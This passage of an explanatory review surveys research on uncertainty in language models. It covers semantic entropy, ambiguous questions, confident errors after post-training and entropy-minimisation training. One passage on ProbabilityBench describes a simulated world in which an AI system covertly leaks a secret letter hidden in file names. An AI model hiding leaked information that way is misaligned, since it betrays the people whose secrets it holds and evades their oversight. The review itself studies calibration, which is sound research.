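| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Number of meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

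Every score predicted correctness less well when questions had several right answers, although the models were about as accurate as on questions with one. Both kinds of entropy lost roughly 30% of their predictive value, and semantic entropy was barely better than token entropy. The scores still did well above chance, since a model that knows none of the right answers also tends to spread its probability over many answers.

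The models' stated confidence degraded most on average, but the effect varied by model. It degraded little for GPT-4.1 and severely for Llama 3.3 70B. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

Earlier work was more favourable to entropy. The paper that introduced MAQA, the dataset these questions come from, found that the top answer becomes less likely as the number of right answers grows, while the total probability of the right answers stays about the same. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that the MAQA paper also found that entropy and agreement between answers remained good measures of the model's uncertainty on such questions, but the size of the top logit did not.

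### Ambiguous questions

Many ordinary questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of the real search queries behind AmbigQA are ambiguous. One asks for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite on the continents but mafic rock under the oceans. Even in TriviaQA, a standard test that many researchers treat as unambiguous, about 16% of questions leave out something important.

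The models that Goloburda and colleagues tested mostly chose one reading of an ambiguous question and answered with apparent confidence. Dividing their probability among the possible readings would have raised their entropy. The models almost never asked for clarification, and their uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on clear questions that they got wrong. A system that uses entropy to decide when to ask for clarification would therefore miss many of the cases where it should ask.

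Under the strict grading, any direct answer to an ambiguous question counted as wrong. That is reasonable for questions that nobody could answer as written, but less so for many everyday ones. Someone who asks whose face is on the ten-dollar bill usually means the American bill and probably wants a confident answer about it.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether entropy predicts errors on ambiguous questions, counting an answer as correct if it fit any accepted reading. The error rate rose steeply with semantic entropy on clear questions but was similar at low and high entropy on ambiguous ones. Giving the error predictor information about which questions were ambiguous raised some prediction–rejection ratios by more than 0.10.

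### Uncertainty in the question and ignorance in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. In the terms used earlier, aleatoric uncertainty is the data entropy, and epistemic uncertainty is the KL divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's. The division isn't always clear for language. For example, a user can remove a question's ambiguity by rephrasing it, although textbooks usually define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible.

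A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers has an entropy of 0.69 nats, whatever the truth is, as in the earlier examples of the councilmen and the coin toss. The table adds a case between these two examples.

| True probabilities of the two answers | Uncertainty in the question (nats) | Ignorance in the model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
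| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |

The model's distribution is the same in all three rows, so no formula applied to it, such as entropy, semantic entropy or the top probability, can separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Low entropy is no better than high entropy as a measure of ignorance. If users intend two readings of a question equally often, and the model gives the answer to one a probability of 0.99 and the answer to the other 0.01, its entropy is only 0.06 nats. Its KL divergence from the true distribution is 1.61 nats, more than twice the highest value in the table.

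*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this problem. As Staliūnaitė and colleagues summarise it, scores based on agreement between sampled answers or between several models are guaranteed to track the model's lack of knowledge only when the question itself adds no uncertainty.

If a question has only one right answer, the KL divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to that answer. Since q can't exceed the probability of the model's top choice, a model that spreads its probability widely must have a large divergence. With several right answers, a wide spread may match the true distribution exactly, so it doesn't imply ignorance.

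Tomov and colleagues tested the prediction on MAQA* and AmbigQA*, two sets of questions with estimated probabilities for each right answer. The uncertainty scores worked well on unambiguous questions but were close to random on ambiguous ones. *Entropy Is Not Enough*, a workshop version of the same work, also describes these datasets.

This is a much larger decline than Goloburda and colleagues found, probably because the two tests measure different things. Tomov and colleagues had the true probabilities, so they could measure how far the model's whole distribution was from them. Goloburda and colleagues checked only whether one answer was acceptable. A model could give one of many right answers every time, and so never make an error, even if its distribution was far from the true one. The smaller decline that Goloburda and colleagues found is therefore more relevant to withholding wrong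 answers.

#### Getting information from outside the distribution

The distribution of answers alone is not enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. One method rewrites the question in several clearer ways and compares the answers to each version. For example, "When did the series *The Office* end?" could mean the American or the British series, with both readings assumed to be equally likely.

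| The model's answers | Total entropy (nats) | Average entropy once the reading is fixed | Difference, attributed to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 for the American series, 2003 for the British | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2013 or 2003 with equal probability, for either series | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2013 for either series | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method correctly finds ambiguity in the first case and ignorance in the second. In the third case, the model lacks the end date of the British series and reuses the American one, so the method misses the ambiguity. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, call this suppression. The opposite error occurs when two rewordings with the same meaning lead the model to different answers, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

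One solution is to measure ambiguity without using answers. A language model lists possible clarifications of the question, the method groups those with the same meaning, and the entropy over the groups measures the ambiguity. On three benchmarks, this detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that use answers, and it needed 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The token saving is more impressive than the accuracy. The method doesn't apply to clear questions with several right answers, such as "Name a desert animal", because they need no clarification.

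A model's internal activations may contain more information about ambiguity than its output distribution. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that semantic entropy distinguished ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of only 0.54, while a simple classifier using activations from a middle layer reached 0.73. The classifier's advantage was smaller on questions with conflicting evidence (0.60 against 0.50), and on TriviaQA both methods scored 0.56.

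### Tests with known probabilities

Researchers rarely know the true probabilities of the possible answers to an ordinary question, so they find it hard to judge how high a model's entropy should be. They can avoid this problem by writing questions about random events whose probabilities they know.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, asked models to complete sentences about chance events, such as drawing a marble from a bag or lightning striking one of a group of trees. When a bag held 98 blue and 99 red marbles, the probability of red was just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Its entropy was therefore about 0.02 nats instead of 0.69. "Red" is still the best guess, but it is wrong almost half the time, so anyone who took the low entropy as a sign of accuracy would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy.

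Lovering and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced entropy too much across the 12 models they tested. Some models also chose answers by their position in the prompt instead of using the numbers in the problem. GPT-4o-mini often chose the first option, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured the second. The comparison with base models is less clear, because in the marble problems base models gave the two colours together only 30% to 54% of their probability.

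A model trained on text doesn't strictly have to match the odds in a bag of marbles, because the best prediction is whatever writers tend to put next, and they may prefer some colours to others. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is an assumption about how models ought to behave. But a preference among writers is unlikely to account for 99.7%.

#### ProbabilityBench

Unlike the marble problems, which state the odds, *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) requires models to learn the odds from examples. In three simulated worlds, the model predicts whether a conference will accept a paper, whether an AI system has leaked a secret and whether a company will default on its debt. Each outcome follows fixed rules, but the memo that the model reads reveals only some of the facts. Dai and colleagues can calculate the exact probability for each memo by adding up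 the probabilities of all the hidden states that would produce it.

In the leak world, for example, an AI system hides a secret letter at a certain position in a file name half the time. Otherwise, the letter at that position is random. Suppose the memo says that the secret is one of four letters, and one of those four appears at that position. A leaked letter always matches, and a random letter matches 4 times in 26, so the probability of a leak is 1/(1 + 4/26), or 87%.

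Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 memos with known outcomes, then asked for the probability of the outcome in each of 300 new cases in each of three worlds. They repeated this three times and scored each model by the average KL divergence between the true and reported probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence in the peer-review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two.

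More examples didn't always help. In a separate test on peer review, going from no examples to 50 lowered the divergence of Jev, a model built for decisions, from 0.248 to 0.203 nats, but raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. For comparison, a model that assigns a probability of 79% when the true probability is 50% has a divergence of about 0.2 nats, and one that assigns 87% has a divergence of about 0.41.

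*ProbabilityBench* provides only indirect evidence about predictive entropy, because it scores the probabilities that models report, which may differ from their token probabilities. KL divergence also doesn't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. Researchers could use the same memos to test entropy directly, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the words "yes" and "no" with the true probabilities.

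### Long generated text

Semantic entropy is harder to apply to longer answers, because two paragraphs rarely mean exactly the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by breaking biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this score identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

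Token entropy has a different problem in long text. It rises as a base model continues its own writing, as an earlier section described. Cao and colleagues measured this by giving models 128 tokens of a human-written encyclopedia article, story or computer program and letting them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. They generated 5,000 continuations for each model and type of text. The models' loss on the human versions stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, so the text became less predictable only when the models wrote it themselves.

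Small prediction errors can cause this. Under a bound from Braverman and colleagues, the entropy at step t can differ from the loss by at most ε + √(εt), where ε is the model's KL divergence from the true distribution. With ε at 0.01 nats, the bound is 0.33 nats at step 10 and 3.2 nats at step 1,000, though the actual difference may be smaller.

#### Whether larger models drift less

Cao and colleagues turned their rare-token explanation into a simple model to predict the effect of scale. The model assumes that a generator goes wrong whenever it produces a token that appeared only once in its training data. If the frequency of the token with rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token after training on m tokens is proportional to m^(1/α − 1).

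For code, α is about 1.5, so the chance falls by about half for each tenfold increase in data. For ordinary text, α is close to 1 and the chance hardly falls, because more training data also brings in new rare words. If α is 1.11, cutting the chance by a factor of ten would take about ten billion times as much data.

Measurements on real models roughly fit this prediction. The table breaks the earlier figures down by model family. Each figure is again how much the gap between entropy and loss shrinks for each tenfold increase in model size.

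| Model families | Articles and stories | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0% | 37% |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | 26% | 55% |

Newer model families improve faster with size. Cao and colleagues speculate that this may be because the developers finish pretraining with cleaner and less varied text, but most developers don't publish their data. The link to word frequencies is also tentative because it rests on three datasets.

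Some of the increase in entropy is a real warning, because the text also gets worse as entropy rises. But Cao and colleagues did not check facts, so their results don't show whether high entropy late in a passage indicates false statements or just incoherent writing.

Assistants can write long, coherent answers because post-training and lower temperatures reduce their entropy. In the experiments, both also increased the loss on human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy fell too far and ended up below the loss.

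Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle remove the gap without increasing its loss. Their procedure makes a token less likely if the text that follows it would have high entropy. The procedure is impractical because it requires a separate predictor of future entropy for every position and every token in the vocabulary. The proof also assumes that these predictors are accurate.

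## Searches for confident wrong answers

Short factual questions with one clear answer are the best place to look for low-entropy errors, because ambiguity and multiple right answers can't explain the errors there. On such questions, post-trained open-weight models give about 5% to 16% of their wrong answers with near certainty, compared with 1% or less for the base versions of the same models. Post-training causes much of this overconfidence. Misconceptions in the training text and unfamiliar inputs can also contribute, although the evidence on misconceptions is thin.

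### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can be confidently wrong because it never learned the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, excluded this explanation by looking only at questions that a model could answer. They used TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with Mistral, Llama and Gemma models of 7 billion to 27 billion parameters. The search had three steps:

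1. They asked each question six times, once with the top token at every step and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The model counted as knowing the answer if it was right every time.
2. They put a short passage before the question and collected the wrong answers. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob only need to pass a test.
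3. They kept the wrong answers whose certainty exceeded a cut-off. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy.

The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B could correctly name hydrogen chloride as the gas that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. But after the passage about the school project, it answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98 and a semantic entropy of almost zero. Across models and measures, between 10% and 40% of the errors exceeded the cut-off.

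Two of the six examples in the paper look right to me, so some of these errors may not be errors. One model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area. That is the standard term, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Another model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the role in the 2018 remake, but the reference answer was the actress from the 1960s original.

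Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the search with 56 more natural prompts, including plain requests for an accurate answer. They checked 40 errors by hand and found that only one was actually correct. Across all prompt types, base models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. With the natural prompts, 9% to 43% of such errors were highly certain, depending on the model, question set and certainty measure. The table shows some of these percentages.

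| Model | TriviaQA, first-token probability | Natural Questions, first-token probability | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 17.6% | 39.6% | 11.2% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.4% | 28.7% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 27.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 24.8% | 28.7% | 20.7% | 24.0% |

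These are percentages of errors, not of all answers. The Mistral base model wrongly answered about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it knew and about 9% of the Natural Questions ones. It therefore made highly certain errors, as measured by first-token probability, on roughly 0.9% and 3.6% of those questions.

To check that the models knew the answers, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' internal activations towards those typical of right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. Highly certain errors also recurred across prompts more often than other errors. This suggests that they aren't random, although a question with a faulty reference answer would also produce the same "error" repeatedly.

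### How the cut-off changes the percentage

Both studies chose the cut-off that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. This cut-off depends on how many right and wrong answers are included, as this invented example shows.

| Confidence | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 80% | 20% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 18% | 25% |
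| Below 0.6 | 2% | 55% |

With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a cut-off of 0.9 misclassifies 40 answers and a cut-off of 0.6 misclassifies 47. The method therefore selects 0.9, and 20% of the wrong answers count as certain. With 1,000 right answers and the same 100 wrong ones, a cut-off of 0.9 misclassifies 220 answers and a cut-off of 0.6 misclassifies 65. The method now selects 0.6, and 45% of the wrong answers count as certain.

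Right answers greatly outnumbered wrong ones in both studies, so Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of each to avoid exaggerating the problem. Even so, the cut-off could be low. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, it was 0.5 for the Mistral base model, and the printed examples from base models had first-token probabilities of only 0.31 to 0.49. About 20% of that model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had at least 0.9. The range of 9% to 43% therefore measures how much right and wrong answers overlap in certainty, not how many errors are nearly certain.

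### Near-certain errors before and after post-training

A fixed cut-off makes models easier to compare. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and post-trained models 22,267 factual questions, whether or not the models knew the answers. They counted an answer as nearly certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The percentages in the table come from their counts.

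| Model | Wrong answers that were nearly certain, base | Wrong answers that were nearly certain, post-trained | Near-certain answers that were wrong, base | Near-certain answers that were wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 10.5% | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.4% | 12.8% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 4.9% | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.6% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
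| Qwen3 14B | 1.0% | 16.5% | 3.7% | 23.5% |

After post-training, between a tenth and a quarter of near-certain answers were wrong. The chat format was partly responsible, but three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as their base versions when both got the same plain prompt. The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Qwen3 8B made either 50 or 92 of these errors before post-training, and either 1,768 or 924 afterwards.

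Preference training caused at least some of the increase. Direct preference optimisation can always lower its loss by widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses, much as cross-entropy can on a single one-hot label. When Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way for eight passes instead of one, near-certain errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With a limit on the gap that training rewards, the model made 1,559 such errors after eight passes, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. (Reinforcement learning for correct answers can also cause overconfidence, for the reasons given earlier.)

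Another cause is that the right answer's probability can be split among several wordings. In an example about St Basil's Cathedral from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), the model gave a total probability of about 0.50 to first tokens that could begin an accepted name, divided among "Saint", "St" and "C". The token "Mos", which begins a wrong answer, had only 0.31, but the model produced it because it was the most likely token.

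Nine instruction-tuned models gave first tokens of the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of their wrong answers. This probably overstates how often the models favoured the right answer, since "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith even if the model goes on to write "Adam Levine". The first token was wrong in only 3% to 10% of errors. In those cases, the wrong token's average probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in instruction-tuned Qwen models, but stayed near 0.30 in base models. The models were therefore not nearly certain in most of these errors, but instruction tuning made larger models more confident in them.

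### Repeated errors and common misconceptions

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as it. Among Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

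Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54 for separating self-consistent errors from correct answers, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. Average token log-probability also performed poorly on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63.

Common misconceptions may cause these errors, because a model should repeat falsehoods that are common in its training text. Different models would then tend to share the errors, since their training texts overlap. However, when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions correctly, but the low figure still suggests that most self-consistent errors are specific to one model. A second model can therefore help detect them. Adding information from Llama 3.1 70B's activations raised the AUROC of a trained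 error detector for Qwen2.5 7B from 0.825 to 0.879 on self-consistent errors.

The near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues found were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month, so these errors don't look like popular myths either.

TruthfulQA provided early evidence on misconceptions in 2021, finding that larger models were generally less truthful, as the argument from repeated falsehoods predicts. Kadavath and colleagues did not see this decline when models chose among lettered options. Neither result shows how often current models repeat misconceptions with low entropy.

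More recent evidence is indirect:

- Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 TriviaQA questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three agreed with the original answer in 4 of one model's 9 errors and 2 of the other's 8. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, but repetition alone doesn't establish the cause, and 17 errors are too few to estimate a rate.
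- *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that false answers generally had higher entropy than true ones, with some overlap at an entropy of about 0.4. It attributes the overlap to misconceptions such as popular misquotations.
- *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested newer commercial models on questions that required them to tell two possibilities apart. With little reasoning, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 7.9% of cases where it knew both and 34.0% where it knew only one. Across the models, wrong answers usually had lower confidence than right ones, but confidence was often still high. For DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning, the two averages were nearly identical.

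The last study shows that newer models still make confident errors, but these are not necessarily misconceptions, and the study's confidence scores may not match predictive entropy. It remains unclear how often the latest models repeat common misconceptions with low entropy.

### Inputs unlike the training data

On unfamiliar inputs, accuracy can fall more than confidence. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared 25 models' results in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A confidence cut-off that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, while on knowledge questions confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy.

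Confidence can also get worse at ranking answers. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that AUROC was 0.01 to 0.17 lower for languages with little training text than for widely used ones in four comparisons. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested a half-billion-parameter model on identifying names in financial text. The AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.80 on familiar text to 0.69 on news and 0.72 on tweets. When the researchers used agreement between samples instead, the names with the highest agreement were less reliable than those with somewhat lower agreement. Such a small model may be unusually fragile.

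Smaller changes to the input can do less damage. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) altered the wording of French inputs and found that accuracy at a given confidence hardly changed when confidence was above 80%, but changed more when it was lower. When Qwen3-14B's confidence was about 46%, it was right 51% of the time on the original inputs and 34% of the time on heavily altered ones. A filter that kept only answers with confidence above 80% would have avoided this problem.

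Entropy can also change when accuracy doesn't. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that several models had significantly different entropies on original and paraphrased sentences, although they were equally accurate on both. Entropy may therefore partly measure how familiar the wording is. However, many of these models scored close to chance, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

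### Consistency and correctness

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most uncertainty scores measure whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct. Semantic entropy and similar methods compare a model's answers with one another, while others prompt the model to say whether its own answer is true. None of these methods checks the answer against an outside source, so a model that consistently repeats a falsehood gets an excellent score. Chen and colleagues treat token entropy separately because it doesn't group answers, but it doesn't check them against the facts either.

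They also found that the answers that look doubtful depend on the score used. For Qwen2.5 32B on a set of science questions, they listed the 10% of answers with the highest semantic entropy and the 10% that the model rated least likely to be true. The two lists shared only about 15% of their entries, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

Consistency does predict correctness, though. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Chen and colleagues respond that such averages are high because models are uncertain about most of their errors, so the averages hide the errors that models make confidently.

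The results from Tan and colleagues fit this response. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so if a score has an AUROC of 0.90 for 80% of errors and 0.45 for the self-consistent 20%, its overall AUROC is 0.81. That is a good result, even though the score can't distinguish a fifth of the errors from correct answers.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose measuring how many errors a score catches when it may flag only a tiny share of right answers, such as 0.1%. Huang and colleagues ran a looser version of this test on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their entropy cut-off flagged 3% of right answers but caught only 4.8% of the errors the model made with near certainty. Entropy helps detect errors in general, but it is poor at detecting confident ones.

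### What passes a low-entropy filter

How much these errors matter to a user depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a filter that accepts only low-entropy answers accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers.

| Accuracy before filtering | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passing answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
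| 90% | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 70% | 560 | 60 | 9.7% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| 30% | 240 | 140 | 37% |

The filter divides the odds of error by four in every row, because right answers are four times as likely to pass as wrong ones. At 90% accuracy the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:36, and at 50% they fall from 1:1 to 1:4. But at 90% accuracy, the filter also withholds 180 right answers for every 80 wrong ones.

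Huang and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B are similar. After post-training, 45% of right answers and 10.5% of wrong ones passed their cut-off of 0.95, so the odds of error were about 4.2 times lower among answers that passed than among all answers. For the base model, 20% of right answers and 0.9% of wrong ones passed, which lowered the odds by a factor of about 22. A smaller share of the base model's answers passed, so a stricter cut-off for the post-trained model might reduce the difference.

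Pass rates also depend on the kind of question. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy signal reversed on questions about citations. It also notes that a trained refusal such as "I don't know" has low entropy, so an entropy filter would let it through with the confident answers.

A stricter entropy cut-off can't remove errors that have zero entropy. Suppose these make up 10% of a model's wrong answers, and the filter stops all the other wrong answers but passes 80% of the right ones. If the model is 90% accurate, 1.4% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it is 50% accurate, 11% are wrong. Reducing these error rates further would require information from outside the model's distribution, such as a second model or a reliable source.

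## Experiments that lower entropy on purpose

Low entropy goes with correct answers in most of the measurements above, but those measurements don't show how lowering entropy affects accuracy. Entropy minimisation tests this directly by training a model, without labels, to lower the entropy of its own predictions. In image classifiers and language models, accuracy usually rises briefly and then falls while entropy keeps decreasing. Part of the early gain in language models comes from better answer formatting rather than better reasoning.

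### Origins in image classification

Entropy minimisation comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Grandvalet and Bengio did early work on it in 2004. The method assumes that the boundary between two classes should run through a region with few examples, so a classifier that is uncertain about many examples has probably put the boundary in the wrong place. In 2020, the Tent method applied the idea to trained classifiers that face new kinds of images, such as photographs blurred by motion. Tent was motivated by the observation that classifiers were more accurate on images where their entropy was low.

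In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found that this correlation explains little of Tent's success. They removed every image that the classifier initially got right. These made up 45% of the images and included many of those with the lowest entropy. Tent still raised accuracy on other images by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when it used all the images.

They explain this through embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent images before it classifies them. Lowering entropy pulls the embeddings into tighter clusters. At first the clusters stay close to the embeddings of the original training images, and accuracy rises. After many updates the clusters drift away from them, and accuracy falls. The clusters tightened in both phases in more than 98% of cases, so tighter clusters and lower entropy do not guarantee better predictions.

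The outcome also depends on how biased the classifier is at the start. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026), a classifier labelled 25.5% of a set of foggy photographs as geysers before entropy minimisation and 99.3% afterwards, although only 0.2% showed geysers. On tissue samples from one hospital, about half of which contained tumours, the share labelled normal rose from 85% to 100%. On samples from another hospital, where the initial bias was milder, the share fell from 63% to 52%, close to the true 50%.

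### Gains in language models

In May 2025, three groups reported large gains from lowering the entropy of language models:

- Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used 35,000 mathematics problems without their answers. They either fine-tuned the model to lower its token entropy directly or used reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward.
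- Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used GRPO and rewarded each response for low average token entropy.
- Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, lowered token entropy on responses to a single problem, for just ten updates.

The table shows average accuracy. Each group used different benchmarks, so the rows are comparable only within a study.

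| Study | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.9% | 40.2% to 42.9% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19.6% | 19.9% to 20.5% |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.2% | 57.7% |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2% | 51.1% |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0% | 33.1% |
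| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The first row is the most striking, because GRPO trained with the correct answers reached 42.1% in the same setting. Entropy minimisation came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, or slightly exceeded it, without any reward for correctness.

These experiments still made some use of labels. Agarwal and colleagues used performance on a validation set to decide when to stop reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues needed an answer key to pick a problem that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They also reported peak scores, and changing only the random seed could change a run's average score by a factor of two. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems for every benchmark except GSM8K, although they never gave the model the answers.

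Agarwal and colleagues say that lowering entropy works only if the model is already capable at the task and its confidence correlates with correctness. They suspect that Llama gained little because it was weaker at mathematics. They expected confidence to be a poor guide on a task that asks a model to predict a particular person's values, and accuracy there rose from 65.9% to between 66.0% and 66.3%.

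Gao and colleagues likewise found that the gain depended on the strength of the base model. Models already trained with reinforcement learning could get worse. SimpleRL-Zoo's average score, for example, fell from 49.3% to 44.5%.

Rewarding certainty also does little for a model whose entropy is already low. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then rewarded each mixture for certainty. Mixtures with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved, while those at 0.44 or below hardly did.

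Lowering entropy during generation, without changing the model's weights, has a smaller effect. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the logits at every token while keeping the most likely token the same. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on mathematics from 40.5% to 42.0%. Adjusting the temperature at each token instead gave 43.3%.

### How much of the gain is formatting

Mathematics benchmarks usually use a program to look for the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box. A right answer in any other format counts as wrong. Base models often ignore the format, so learning to follow it can raise their scores a lot without improving their mathematics.

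Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500:

| Updates | Right answers in the right format | Right answers in the wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The benchmark would count 28 more correct answers after 20 updates, although the model actually solved two fewer problems. After 40 updates it solved 30 fewer than at the start. (The paper gives the last total as 235, which is the number of wrong answers.)

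Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, also became rarer. Zhang and colleagues think the model began to settle on its first approach too early. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception, since its accuracy kept rising throughout training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of mathematics it had already learned.

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the same six models with a reward for correct formatting alone. On the four benchmarks where they trained and tested on the same problems, accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points with the format reward and 6.5 points with the entropy reward, so formatting could account for about half of the gain. On GSM8K, which had separate test problems, the entropy reward beat the format reward for only three of the six models, and by more than one point only for Mistral 7B.

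Rewards that carry no information about correctness can also raise accuracy by a surprisingly large amount. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 in which random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points and format rewards by 16.4, compared with 26.5 for majority-vote rewards and 28.8 for rewards based on correct answers. The random and format rewards often failed on other model families, so the Qwen results are weak evidence about models in general.

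Chandak and colleagues argue that many such papers also understate the model's score before training because they use poor prompts, sampling settings or answer extraction. On MATH-500, Gao and colleagues measured 53.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, while Agarwal and colleagues report 43.8% for what appears to be the same model. It scored about 64% in other evaluations. Better settings might raise the trained model's score too, so the real gain is unclear until someone tests both versions in the same way.

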